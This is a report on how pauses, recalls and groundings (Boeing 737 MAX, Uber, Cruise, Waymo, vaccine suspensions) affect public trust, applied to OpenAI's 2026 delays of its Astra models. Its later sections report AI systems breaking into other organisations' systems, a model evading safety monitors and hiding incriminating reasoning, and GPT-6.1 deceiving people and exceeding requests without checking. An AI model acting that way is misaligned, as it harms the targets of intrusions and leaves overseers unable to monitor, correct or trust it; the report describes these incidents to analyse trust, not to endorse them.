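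Timing could also explain part of the result. A passive company often waits until complaints or injuries are public, so its shares may have fallen before the period that an event study measures. The finding also doesn't hold everywhere. *The Impact of Product Recall Announcements on Stock Market Reaction*, a study of 29 recalls by Chinese listed companies, found larger losses than in the United States, and later research on Chinese recalls found that investors there punished passive companies more.

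The short-term penalty for acting early seems to reverse over time. Shankar and Liu examined 280 car recalls between 2005 and 2015 (MSI, *Long-term Effects of Product Recalls on Firm Value*). Texas A&M University's *Crisis Management Strategies And The Long-Term Effects Of Product Recalls* (2017) reports that voluntary recalls and better repair efforts both reduced the long-run damage to shareholders. This would make sense if hidden defects usually become public eventually, because a company that stays quiet would then only delay its loss and make it larger.

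Well-run companies may be more likely to recall their cars voluntarily, in which case good management would explain any better outcomes after voluntary recalls. Forced and voluntary recalls can also differ in size. Marcus and Bromiley report that in the early decades of American car recalls, those initiated by the regulator covered about 90,000 vehicles on average, compared with 18,000 for those initiated by manufacturers.

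Managers seem to know that being the first to announce a recall is expensive. University of Notre Dame's *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties* describes research in which the first carmaker to announce a recall suffered a stock market penalty up to 67% larger than the penalties for those that followed. As a result, recalls came in clusters. In August 2017, for example, Ford recalled cars with leaky fuel tank valves, and Honda and Chrysler announced recalls within days. The date of a recall therefore doesn't always show when the company discovered the problem.

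### Spillover to rival makes

A recall could help rivals by sending them customers, or hurt them by making people suspicious of similar products. Borah and Tellis (2016), in *Halo (Spillover) Effects in Social Media*, tracked online comments about 48 car models during a series of recalls. Complaints about one model led to more complaints about other models of the same brand and about rivals' cars of a similar type. The effect was strongest between brands from the same country, and it was stronger from a dominant brand to a weaker one than the reverse.

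The American Marketing Association's *Brands May Suffer Impact from Rivals' Bad Press* reports that a 1% rise in concerns about a rival's model cost a carmaker $3.8 million in monthly revenue. Advertisements apologising for a recall further hurt both the recalled brand and its rivals, perhaps because they reminded people of the recall. These estimates rely on the order in which comments and sales changed, not on an experiment, so a news story that affected several brands at once could explain some of the apparent spillover.

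Toy recalls provide a clearer case. American regulators issued 212 recalls of toys and other children's products in 2007, many more than in earlier years. *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, 2012) found that manufacturers with recalls sold fewer toys of the recalled types, but found no drop in sales of their other types of toy. Manufacturers without any recalls also lost substantial sales. Parents seem to have concluded that certain types of toy were dangerous, whoever made them, rather than that certain companies were careless. A long run of recalls by many companies probably encouraged that conclusion more than a single recall would have.

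Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) note in a review that research on recalls has historically focused on their negative consequences, although some scholars have examined whether companies learn from recalls and then make more reliable products.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, one flown by Lion Air in October 2018 and one by Ethiopian Airlines on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the plane on 11 March and dozens of other countries followed. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not ground it until 13 March. On 18 November 2020, the FAA cleared the plane to fly again after design changes and new training requirements for pilots, and American Airlines resumed passenger flights with it on 29 December.

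Polls taken during the grounding suggested that many people would avoid the Boeing 737 MAX when it returned. CBS News' *Americans who know of Boeing's 737 Max don't want to fly* reported on a December 2019 Bank of America survey of 2,135 Americans, in which only 20% of those who knew of the MAX thought it was safe and would fly on it right away. Travel Market Report's *Many Consumers Don't Want to Fly the 737 MAX When It Returns* described a survey in which 14% would "definitely" fly on it within six months of its return.

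Willingness to fly on the MAX was still low just before it returned to service. In an Ipsos (2020) poll of 1,005 Americans on 8 and 9 December 2020, 26% said they were likely to fly on one straight away, and 37% said they were likely to once it had been in the air for at least six months.

Only 39% of adults were familiar with the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, down from about half in an earlier poll, according to *U.S. fliers less familiar with Boeing 737 MAX crashes two years on* (Kahn and Rucinski, 2020). Once pollsters had reminded people what the MAX was, more than half said they would probably avoid it. Passengers get no such reminder when they book a flight, so the poll partly created the worry it measured. Enthusiasts, who needed no reminder, were more relaxed. In a Twitter poll by an aviation journalist, cited in Runway Girl Network's *Will you fly the MAX* (2020), 60% of 3,231 people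 said they would be comfortable on the plane, though anyone could vote.

Bookings looked very different from the polls. For an MIT master's thesis, *A Statistical Analysis of the Potential Impact of Boeing 737 MAX Crashes*, Zhang (2020) counted the occupied seats on airlines' online seat maps. American Airlines and Air Canada had scheduled the MAX for August and September 2020, and planned to switch the aircraft on certain flights without changing the timetable. Zhang could therefore compare bookings on those flights before and after the planned switch. On two routes, he found no significant sign that passengers were avoiding the MAX.

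That result is weak evidence on its own. Few people were booking autumn travel at the start of the pandemic, passengers with the cheapest tickets couldn't choose a seat, and some booking sites didn't make the aircraft type obvious. A small study can also miss moderate avoidance.

The airlines' experience also suggests that few passengers avoided the MAX after it returned to service. American's first MAX flights were full, according to Skift (2021), although they carried officials and aviation fans, and the following days fell in the New Year holiday. American and United told passengers which flights used the MAX and let them switch for free. United withdrew the offer within a few months because "swaps were minimal", a spokesperson told TravelGumbo's *Flyers OK with 737 MAX*, and American described its MAX bookings as comparable to those for other aircraft. Both airlines had an interest in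 saying so, but United would have had little reason to drop the offer so soon if many passengers had been using it.

Full planes do not prove that passengers had regained confidence, because some might have flown on a plane they distrusted if it was cheaper. Arnold Barnett, the MIT statistician who supervised Zhang's thesis, pointed out in INFORMS's *When Boeing's 737 MAX Returns to the Skies* (2020) that airlines' pricing software would cut fares on MAX flights if people began to avoid them. Researchers would therefore need to compare fares as well as bookings. Divakaruni and Navarro's *Capacity Disruptions and Pricing* (2025) shows that the loss of aircraft also affected fares during the grounding, so fares from that period can't be used to measure distrust.

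Barnett had predicted that MAX flights would be full, partly because polls had misled people before. After security officers dragged a passenger off a United flight in 2017, 44% of people who knew about it told pollsters they would pay 30% more and change planes rather than fly United nonstop, but United's passenger numbers and profits rose. As a counterexample, he cited Southwest Airlines, which estimated that it lost $100 million in revenue after an exploding engine killed a passenger in 2018. He thought the difference was that Southwest passengers could imagine the same thing happening again, whereas experts around the world would have examined the MAX before it flew again.

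The crashes, the grounding and months of revelations about Boeing all affected opinion of the MAX, and no study has separated their effects. The DC-10, an older aircraft, allows a rough comparison because regulators grounded it for more than a month after a crash in Chicago in 1979, but not after another fatal crash in Iowa in 1989.

| DC-10 crash | Grounded? | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|
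| Chicago, 1979 | Yes | No significant change in the market share of airlines flying it six to nine months later |
| Iowa, 1989 | No | Bookings fell substantially at first, and the avoidance faded within six months |

Passengers came back in about the same time with and without a grounding. Two crashes are far too few to show that a grounding makes no difference, especially since the 1979 study didn't measure the first few months, when any effect would probably have been largest. But they do show that people can avoid a plane after a crash even if it isn't grounded, and that a grounding doesn't have to cause lasting avoidance.

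On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Alaska grounded its 65 MAX 9s (Atlas Travel, 2024), and the FAA then ordered inspections of the type. Searches on the travel site Kayak that excluded the MAX 9 rose fifteenfold, according to AVweb's *Booking Tool Allows Passengers To Opt Out Of Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*. Very few people normally use such a filter, so this could still be a small share of travellers. Because the airline and the regulator acted so soon after the accident, the searches can't show whether people were reacting to the accident, the grounding or the FAA's order.

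### Uber's halt after the death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber stopped its tests in every city the next day. Eight days after the crash, Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test there. Toyota, which was not involved, paused its own tests on American roads because it worried about the emotional effect on its test drivers.

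Uber halted testing quickly and voluntarily, giving up months of it in a competitive field. But the halt seems to be weak evidence that Uber cared about safety, because any company would probably have stopped after its car killed someone, and Uber could expect the authorities to stop it if it carried on.

The crash investigation revealed more about whether Uber was careful. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that the person supervising the car had been looking at a phone. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. The board also criticised Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor monitoring of its operators. Uber restarted limited tests in Pittsburgh in December 2018, with two employees in each car, and sold its self-driving division two years later.

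### Cruise in October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi braked but hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

Cruise met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles the following day. According to the department, the company showed them video only up to the taxi's first stop, and they learned about the dragging later from another agency. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate reported that employees had tried to play the whole video, but a poor internet connection had probably interfered. The firm also said that nobody had told the officials about the dragging. It blamed poor leadership and hostility to regulators rather than a plan to deceive. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted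 to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash.

The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October because it considered the cars unsafe and the company's account misleading. Two days later Cruise paused its driverless cars nationwide and said it wanted to earn back public trust. The pause changed nothing in San Francisco, where Cruise had already lost the right to operate. Cruise did give up service in other cities, such as Phoenix and Houston, but by then the public had heard that it might have misled a regulator.

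Cruise then recalled 950 cars to correct their software, and its chief executive resigned. In 2024 Cruise returned to a few cities with human drivers, but it never restarted its driverless taxi service. GM stopped funding the service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Distrust may have added to the delay and the cost, but GM's decision doesn't measure public opinion.

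The Cruise case suggests that a pause can't make up for withholding information about the accident that led to it. It doesn't show how the pause alone affected trust. The permit suspension, the news about the video and Cruise's pause reached the public within three days, so their effects would have been hard to separate even with a daily survey. To isolate the effect of a pause, researchers would need a company that had the same kind of accident, reported it fully and then stopped operating.

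Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was operating in the same city as Cruise, but California did not suspend it. Waymo's paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 250,000 a week in April 2025. Any distrust that spread from Cruise was too weak to stop its closest rival from growing. But Waymo was also adding cars and cities, and it might have grown faster without the Cruise scandal.

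### Waymo's recalls

Waymo has recalled its cars repeatedly without stopping its service. In May 2025 it announced a recall of 1,212 cars that could hit gates and chains across the road. It had already fixed the problem with a software update that reached the whole fleet in December 2024. In December 2025 it recalled more than 3,000 cars because they could drive past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off.

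The school-bus recall followed a disagreement about whether to pause. The school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded a series of violations and asked Waymo not to operate while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo declined and relied on software updates instead, and the district reported further violations after one of them. With the recall, Waymo admitted a defect but gave up no rides. A pause during school travel hours would have been much stronger evidence of its commitment to safety, because Waymo would have lost income to protect children who were not its customers.

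Waymo stopped its San Francisco service in December 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic lights and some of its cars blocked junctions. It resumed the next day. Passengers could see why the service had stopped and when the cause had gone away, so this pause was unusually easy to understand. That makes it a poor guide to pauses where only the company can see the hazard.

### Fear of all driverless cars

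The American Automobile Association (AAA) regularly asks American drivers how they would feel about riding in a fully self-driving car. Its surveys are the best available evidence of how events at one company affect trust in the whole technology.

| AAA survey | Afraid | What had happened since the previous survey shown |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2017 | 63% | |
| April 2018 | 73% | The death in Tempe and Uber's halt |
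| January 2019 | 71% | Uber restarted limited tests |
| Early 2022 | 55% | AAA had begun to offer "unsure" as an answer |
| January 2023 | 68% | No pause comparable to Uber's or Cruise's |
| January 2024 | 66% | Cruise's crash, suspension and pause |
| January 2025 | 61% | GM ended Cruise's taxi service |

Fear rose by ten points around the time of the Uber crash. The death is a more likely cause than the halt because it was bigger news, but the two happened within two days of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. A Tesla driver using Autopilot also died in a crash that month, and some respondents may have had that in mind. Fear had been even higher in early 2017, at 78%, so it could change a lot without a pause.

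Fear did not rise similarly after the Cruise affair. It was two points lower in January 2024 than a year earlier, and the largest increase in the later surveys, 13 points, came in the year before Cruise's crash. However, national surveys could miss even a large local increase, such as one in San Francisco, because Cruise's taxis ran in only a few cities.

Annual surveys also miss fear that rises and fades between two rounds, as avoidance of the DC-10 did in 1989. More frequent surveys would reveal it, but they still couldn't separate the effect of an accident from that of a halt announced the next day. An experiment could, by giving all participants the same account of a crash and telling only a random half that the company had taken its cars off the road.

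## How far does this evidence carry over to AI release delays?

The earlier cases are a good guide to how people will treat a delayed AI model and its substitutes. They are a poorer guide to trust in the developer, because governments and regulators made most of the decisions that researchers have studied. They are also a poor guide to recovery, because a delayed model may never return in a form that people recognise.

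### How AI delays differ

Most AI delays come before release, so nobody worries that the product has already harmed them or loses something they relied on. The reaction should therefore be milder and more favorable to the developer than the reaction to a suspended vaccine. But the British had good experience with the AstraZeneca vaccine to weigh against the bad news, and people have no such experience with an unreleased model.

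The closest earlier parallel is from September 2020, when AstraZeneca and the University of Oxford paused their vaccine trial because of a serious safety issue, then restarted it within a week. Fierce Pharma reported on a survey by a marketing company in which 32% of Americans said the news had "significantly reduced" their confidence in a COVID-19 vaccine. The share who would take one as soon as it was ready had fallen six points from a month before, to 27%. People can evidently worry about a product they can't yet get. But the 32% comes from asking people how the news changed their views, a type of question Graham and Coppock criticised, and daily political coverage of the vaccines may also have affected the results.

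When OpenAI postponed its open model in July 2025, Altman pointed out that a company can't take back a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, once they're released (OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025)). Cars and painkillers can be recalled, so this gives people an added reason to approve of delaying an open model.

A company that withholds a model may still use it internally, however. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear view in interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected AI companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and 20% expected a public release. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that developing and testing models internally is becoming riskier. A delay should earn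 less trust if people learn that the company is still using the model and has only given up selling it.

AI developers usually delay releases by choice. A voluntary delay reveals more about a developer's motives than one ordered by the authorities, so it should affect trust in the company more, raising it if people believe the stated reason and lowering it if they don't. Lost trust should also be harder to recover after a voluntary delay. The EMA could reassure people about the AstraZeneca vaccine in a way that a developer can't about its own model, because the EMA didn't sell the vaccine.

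OpenAI was partly following its own rule when it paused in August 2026. According to Fortune (2026), its Preparedness Framework committed it to pausing development once a model presented a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI wrote that rule and can rewrite it, but people may still give more credit for a rule than for a single good decision. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) describes a study in which people rated how various reports would change their trust in the managers of a nuclear plant. On a scale that ran up to 3, they predicted that good policies would raise their trust by 1.69 points and good single events by 0.83. The study had only about 36 participants, and their predictions may not match how they would actually react.

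People who are wary of a delayed model can keep using an older one or switch to a rival's. In this respect they are more like Americans in 2021 than South Africans, so a delay should have little effect on how much people use AI overall. But wariness of one model may spread to others more than wariness of one vaccine did. According to YouGov, the Johnson & Johnson pause didn't significantly change Americans' views even of AstraZeneca's vaccine, which used similar technology.

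People seem to distinguish less between AI systems than between people. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) gave 720 Americans a story about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human, that either did its job normally or deliberately downloaded malicious software as an excuse for falling behind. The chatbot's misconduct made people rate it 1.9 points more capable of wrongdoing on a seven-point scale, and chatbots in general 1.2 points more. A human assistant's misconduct had a similar effect on ratings of human assistants in general. In a second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name and participants rated all AIs and all humans. Misconduct still harmed the reputation of the whole group when the assistant was an AI, but not when it was a human. Both experiments used fictional wrongdoing, so they are more relevant to a delay that follows an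 incident than to a purely precautionary one.

AI companies also start with little public trust. About three-quarters of Americans have little or none in the companies' leaders, according to Quinnipiac University Poll. That doesn't necessarily stop a delay from helping. In the earlier worked example, a pause raised the chance that a developer was careful from 50% to 84%. For someone who starts at 20%, the new estimate is

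0.2 × 0.26 / (0.2 × 0.26 + 0.8 × 0.048) ≈ 58%,

where 0.26 and 0.048 are the shares of products that careful and careless developers pause. This is a gain of 38 points, slightly more than the 34 points for someone who started at 50%. But suppose the same person believes that careless developers often pause for publicity, so that 0.048 becomes 0.28. The estimate then slips from 20% to 19%. Distrust is an obstacle mainly when it makes people suspicious of the delay itself.

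In *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. People with clear views for or against it interpreted events to fit those views, while people in the middle were affected more by bad news than good. Eiser and White report that bad news also affected trust in the nuclear industry more than good news did, but good news had the greater effect on trust in the drug industry, which people viewed less negatively. Any trust gained from an AI delay should therefore be smaller when trust is low to begin with.

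The product can also harm people who don't use it. People could avoid the blood clots of 2021 by refusing the vaccine, but refusing to use Astra would not protect them from being hacked with it. In the same summer, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on the website of the US congressman Ted Lieu. This kind of fear should lead people to demand regulation more than to stop using the product, so usage figures would understate it. As with Waymo and the school buses, stopping to protect outsiders should earn a developer extra credit. However, the delay may not protect them if a rival is about to release a similar model.

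Finally, an AI delay may have no visible end. Tylenol and natalizumab came back under the same names, but a developer may replace a delayed model with a newer one within months, or sell a weaker version. One of the interviewed researchers expected companies to train a powerful model, never release it, and sell cheaper models derived from it. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), OpenAI said it would eventually release Astra. But on 18 August OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold, and the company gave no start date.

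If a delay ends quietly, the public may never learn whether the hazard was real, and a careful developer loses much of the credit it could have earned. Damage to the product's reputation should also fade faster, because the developer no longer offers the model that people learned to distrust.

### What counts as a good outcome

Researchers studying the vaccine pauses generally treated lower uptake as harmful. That was reasonable because regulators had concluded that the vaccines' benefits outweighed their risks, and people who refused them also left others less protected. These points may not hold for a powerful AI model. Its benefits and risks may be unclear when the developer delays it, and if the hazard is hacking, wider use could endanger other people. People might therefore be right to be more reluctant to use the model.

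A better question is therefore whether people's reliance on a model matches how reliable and safe it is. *From tools to thieves* (2025) notes that people who trust AI too little miss out on its benefits, while those who trust it too much rely on it when they shouldn't.

*Safety Nudges* (2026) describes an attempt to reduce over-reliance by showing chatbot users warnings about risks. Users then rated the chatbots' answers as less consistently correct, but their overall trust in chatbots didn't change. The researchers had hoped for this fall in confidence in the answers, though it would have looked like a failure in a vaccine study. They didn't measure the answers' accuracy, so the study can't show that users became better at judging them. The ratings before and after the warnings also covered different periods, so something else may have contributed to the change.

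Jain and Lorgelly concluded that regulators should be wary of departing from their usual safety monitoring just to protect public confidence. The case for that advice is stronger for an untested AI model, because nobody yet knows how much confidence it deserves.

### Six predictions

The percentages below are rough judgements of how likely each prediction is to hold in a typical case.

1. If a developer delays a named model, confidence in that model will fall more than general use of AI (85%). The vaccine pauses of 2021 and the return of the 737 MAX both support this. In the United Kingdom, King's College London's *Preference for AZ vaccine declines* (2021) found that fewer people preferred AstraZeneca's vaccine than a month earlier, but many more wanted to be vaccinated as soon as possible. The main reason for doubt is an experiment, summarised in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task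 Human-AI Interaction* (2026), in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated ones. The prediction would be wrong if total AI use fell as sharply as willingness to use the delayed model.

2. If the delay follows harm caused by an AI system, people will also think worse of other developers' models (65%). This is what one would expect from Manoli and colleagues' experiments and the toy recalls of 2007, although the American vaccine evidence points the other way. Steady ratings of rival models before and after a widely reported incident would count against it.

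3. If a delay raises trust in the developer, it will do so mainly among people who already trust AI companies (70%). Carrieri, Guthmuller and Wübker (2023), in *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy*, used weekly data on more than 35,000 people in the EU. Hesitancy rose by 4 percentage points in the week after the AstraZeneca suspensions, and the effect was mostly short-lived. The rise was over 8 points larger among people with low trust in science than among those with high trust, who seemed unaffected. This is better evidence about who loses confidence than about who gains it, but Salmon and colleagues found both patterns after the Johnson & Johnson pause. In Just Capital's survey, 72% of daily AI users said a pause would raise their trust in AI models, compared with 21% of people who opposed one. An equal or larger gain among people who distrusted AI companies would count against the prediction.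 It would be best to look for this in a randomised experiment, because people who give an unusually low rating in one survey tend to give a higher one in the next, whatever has happened in between.

4. If a developer delays a model after hiding an incident, trust in the developer will fall once the public finds out (90%). Cruise is the closest real case, although nobody measured trust in it directly. Eiser and White asked people about eight events at a nuclear plant, which differed in whether there was a danger, whether the managers acted on it and whether they were open about it. Trust fell heavily only when managers missed a danger and covered it up. Conchie and Burns (2008), in *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations*, found in a survey of 393 student nurses that a lack of communication about risks reduced trust more than open communication raised it. The prediction would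 fail if trust were no lower after the public had learned of both the incident and the concealment. A fall wouldn't show that the delay was a mistake, since trust might have fallen further without it.

5. If a developer is open about a delay and the hazard turns out not to be real, trust in the developer will not fall (60%). In the nuclear study, managers who shut the plant down and warned residents because of a faulty alarm gained trust, even more than managers who openly responded to a real danger. White and Eiser (2006), in *Marginal Trust in Risk Managers*, call this the "False Alarm Effect". AI developers may benefit less from it because a warning can also advertise the product. As Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI needs to hit pause*, observed, one way to see OpenAI's slowdown is that its models are getting "scarily powerful". A clear drop in trust after outside testers found a delayed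 model safe would count against the prediction.

6. If a developer repeatedly delays models without showing what it has fixed, each delay will earn less trust than the one before (65%). Japan's long HPV suspension and the recovery of natalizumab suggest that a visible remedy matters, but neither involved a series of pauses. Eiser and White tested only single false alarms, and they expected people to lose patience with several in a row, as in the story of the boy who cried wolf. The prediction would be wrong if a third or fourth unexplained delay raised trust as much as the first.

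## How has the public responded when AI developers delayed releases?

OpenAI slowed, paused or withheld its Astra models several times in the second half of 2026, but nobody seems to have measured how any of these decisions affected public trust in the company. Polls from the period show that most Americans like the idea of a pause and that few trust AI companies. In one series, views of AI improved just after OpenAI withheld a model, but so much else happened in those weeks that the decision may not have contributed.

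### From Astra to GPT-6.2

OpenAI announced the first delay on Friday 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The night before, it had concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model counts as Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models no higher than "High".

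OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and let the rest continue. It also voluntarily told the White House. According to Axios, this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber concerns. But OpenAI had not published a release date for Astra, so outsiders could not tell how late the model would be.

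On 18 August OpenAI announced a wider pause. It had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. That part of the pause had ended before the announcement, but the company's largest planned training run was still on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any of its development over safety concerns. OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

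The reason for the pause was hard to summarise. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", the platform its agents had hacked in July. Two weeks later it wrote that it had paused training after that incident to harden its systems. A pollster asking about "the pause" would have had to decide which pause to describe and which reason to give.

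On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI also published evidence of its improvements. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. These results are closer to a visible fix than anything Japan's health ministry could offer during the HPV scare, but OpenAI ran the tests itself and most people can't check them.

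OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the slowdown. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations got access first and that paying ChatGPT customers would follow within days. Only a small group of trusted testers could use its most powerful hacking abilities. According to Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*, Altman said the model had been slow to arrive because it set a new standard for safety, and predicted that it would be "worth the wait".

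In the *Safety overview* (2026) it published at launch, OpenAI said Astra was better aligned than Sol, meaning that it more reliably did what people intended, but also harder to monitor. Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to try.

On 28 September, 25 days after the launch, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's own researchers had raised concerns during internal tests, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the report the same day. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had been willing to exceed people's requests without checking with them, Ray reported. The public first learned of this decision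 from a newspaper, and the concern was that the model might deceive its users, whereas OpenAI had announced its August delay itself, mainly over hacking.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days later, together with a cheaper model for everyday work. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from OpenAI, opened with professional work, efficiency and cost. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a long technical document about safety, has a section on deception. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1, so customers could not compare it with GPT-6.2 Astra and judge whether OpenAI had been right to withhold it.

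The first published reactions came from people who work on AI policy. Axios quoted Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who saw the August pause as a positive sign and a possible guide for the future. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, told Axios that it would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause" to keep humans in charge. Both had followed the subject for years, so their views are weak evidence of what people who had barely heard of Astra thought.

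### Support for a pause in principle

The most direct evidence on pauses and trust comes from Just Capital, a non-profit that promotes responsible business. It surveyed 1,000 American adults online on 18 August 2026. Of these, 72% supported pausing or slowing AI development so that each new model could be evaluated more carefully, half of them strongly. Support was 78% among both daily AI users and those who used it a few times a week. Less frequent users were more often unsure.

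| Share who said a pause would increase their trust in | AI models | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 55% | 51% |
| Daily AI users | 72% | 54% |
| People who opposed a pause | 21% | 31% |

Most of these gains were small. Only 17% of all adults said a pause would increase their trust in models "a lot", and 18% said so for companies. Daily users stood out mainly in their answers about models. Their figure for companies was just three points above the national one, so heavy use of AI seems to go with warmer feelings about the product rather than the firms that make it.

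Just Capital asked people who said a pause would make no difference to explain why. In this group, 43% said a pause would not change their distrust of AI, and 23% said they already trusted AI. About half of all adults expected a pause to increase trust, so the people whose distrust would not change made up at most about a fifth of the sample. The published results do not include a separate figure for people whose trust would fall.

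When supporters of a pause were asked what they most wanted companies to address during it, 21% chose data privacy and security, 20% chose safety, loss of control or harm caused by AI, and 16% chose accuracy. Another 23% named no particular concern. OpenAI's delays were about hacking, deception and control, so many supporters wanted a pause to address other concerns.

The wording also made a pause easy to support, because it grouped people who only wanted to slow development with those who wanted to stop it. When Just Capital asked about possible downsides, 40% said it would be a major problem if the United States lost its technological or military dominance, and 33% said the same about falling behind Chinese models. These worries could matter more when only one American company pauses and its rivals continue.

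All the interviews took place on the day OpenAI announced its wider pause. Some respondents must have answered before the announcement, and others may have just read about it. Just Capital could in principle compare answers given before and after the announcement, as Albanese and colleagues did around the European regulator's press conference in 2021, but the comparison would probably show very little because few people would have heard the news within hours.

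Many Americans supported a pause long before Astra. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which surveyed 2,000 adults the previous autumn, just under two-thirds backed an immediate pause until developers proved that advanced AI was safe, and nearly three-quarters backed slow, heavily regulated development. The questions differ too much from Just Capital's to show whether support grew, but the 72% was not just a reaction to that week's news.

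The two surveys had conflicting results on who wants a pause. Just Capital found that support for a pause was strongest among daily users. In the 2025 survey, an immediate pause was one of the three most popular policies among people who had never used AI tools or had tried them once or twice, but not among daily users. Daily users were also among the groups most open to unrestricted development, with 39% in favour.

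The daily users in Just Capital's survey were the strongest supporters of a pause, but they were also more likely than other people to call each of its five possible downsides a major problem. One possible explanation is that some of them tended to agree with whatever the survey put to them. Or they may have thought harder about the subject. But careless answers are a known problem in surveys that anyone can join. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026), Roser cites an online poll of this kind in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When the Pew Research Center put the question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed.

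Pollsters can check for careless respondents by asking about something that doesn't exist. Researchers at Caltech, for example, included a fictional company when they asked registered voters which technology companies they had heard of. Just Capital set quotas for age, education and gender and weighted its results by party and race, but these steps correct only for who took part, not for how carefully they answered. It also could not calculate a margin of error because it did not draw its sample at random.

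### Opinion before and after the delays

Americans had become more negative about AI before OpenAI's delays. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in May 2026. Among adults under 30, it fell from 30% to 20%. The share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to 39%. Morning Consult found that trust in the AI industry had peaked in October 2025. A researcher comparing 2025 with late 2026 could easily blame the delays for a decline that began months earlier.

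Publication dates can mislead in the same way. On 16 September, two weeks after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Pew reported that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. But Pew had done the interviews in June, before the launch.

The best-known results from after the first delays come from an October poll by The Associated Press and the research centre NORC. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought it was too fast. So two months of publicised delays had not persuaded most people that developers were going slowly enough. But the article gives no earlier figure for the same question, so these results don't show whether the delays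 changed anyone's mind.

Navigator Research polled Americans about AI before and after a delay. *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) reports that 42% viewed AI favourably and 51% unfavourably in September. In a survey on 1–5 October, days after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, 46% viewed it favourably and 45% unfavourably.

| Poll | When people answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
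| Gallup | May | 27% trust businesses to use AI responsibly |
| Pew, cited by Roser | 22–28 June | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% the reverse |
| Just Capital | 18 August | 51% say a pause would raise their trust in AI companies |
| Navigator Research | September | AI 42% favourable, 51% unfavourable |
| Navigator Research | 1–5 October | AI 46% favourable, 45% unfavourable |
| AP-NORC, reported by Fortune | Published 8 October | 64% say AI is developing too fast |
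| Ipsos, cited by Roser | 9–13 October | 17% call AI "extremely bad" for society, 2% "extremely good" |

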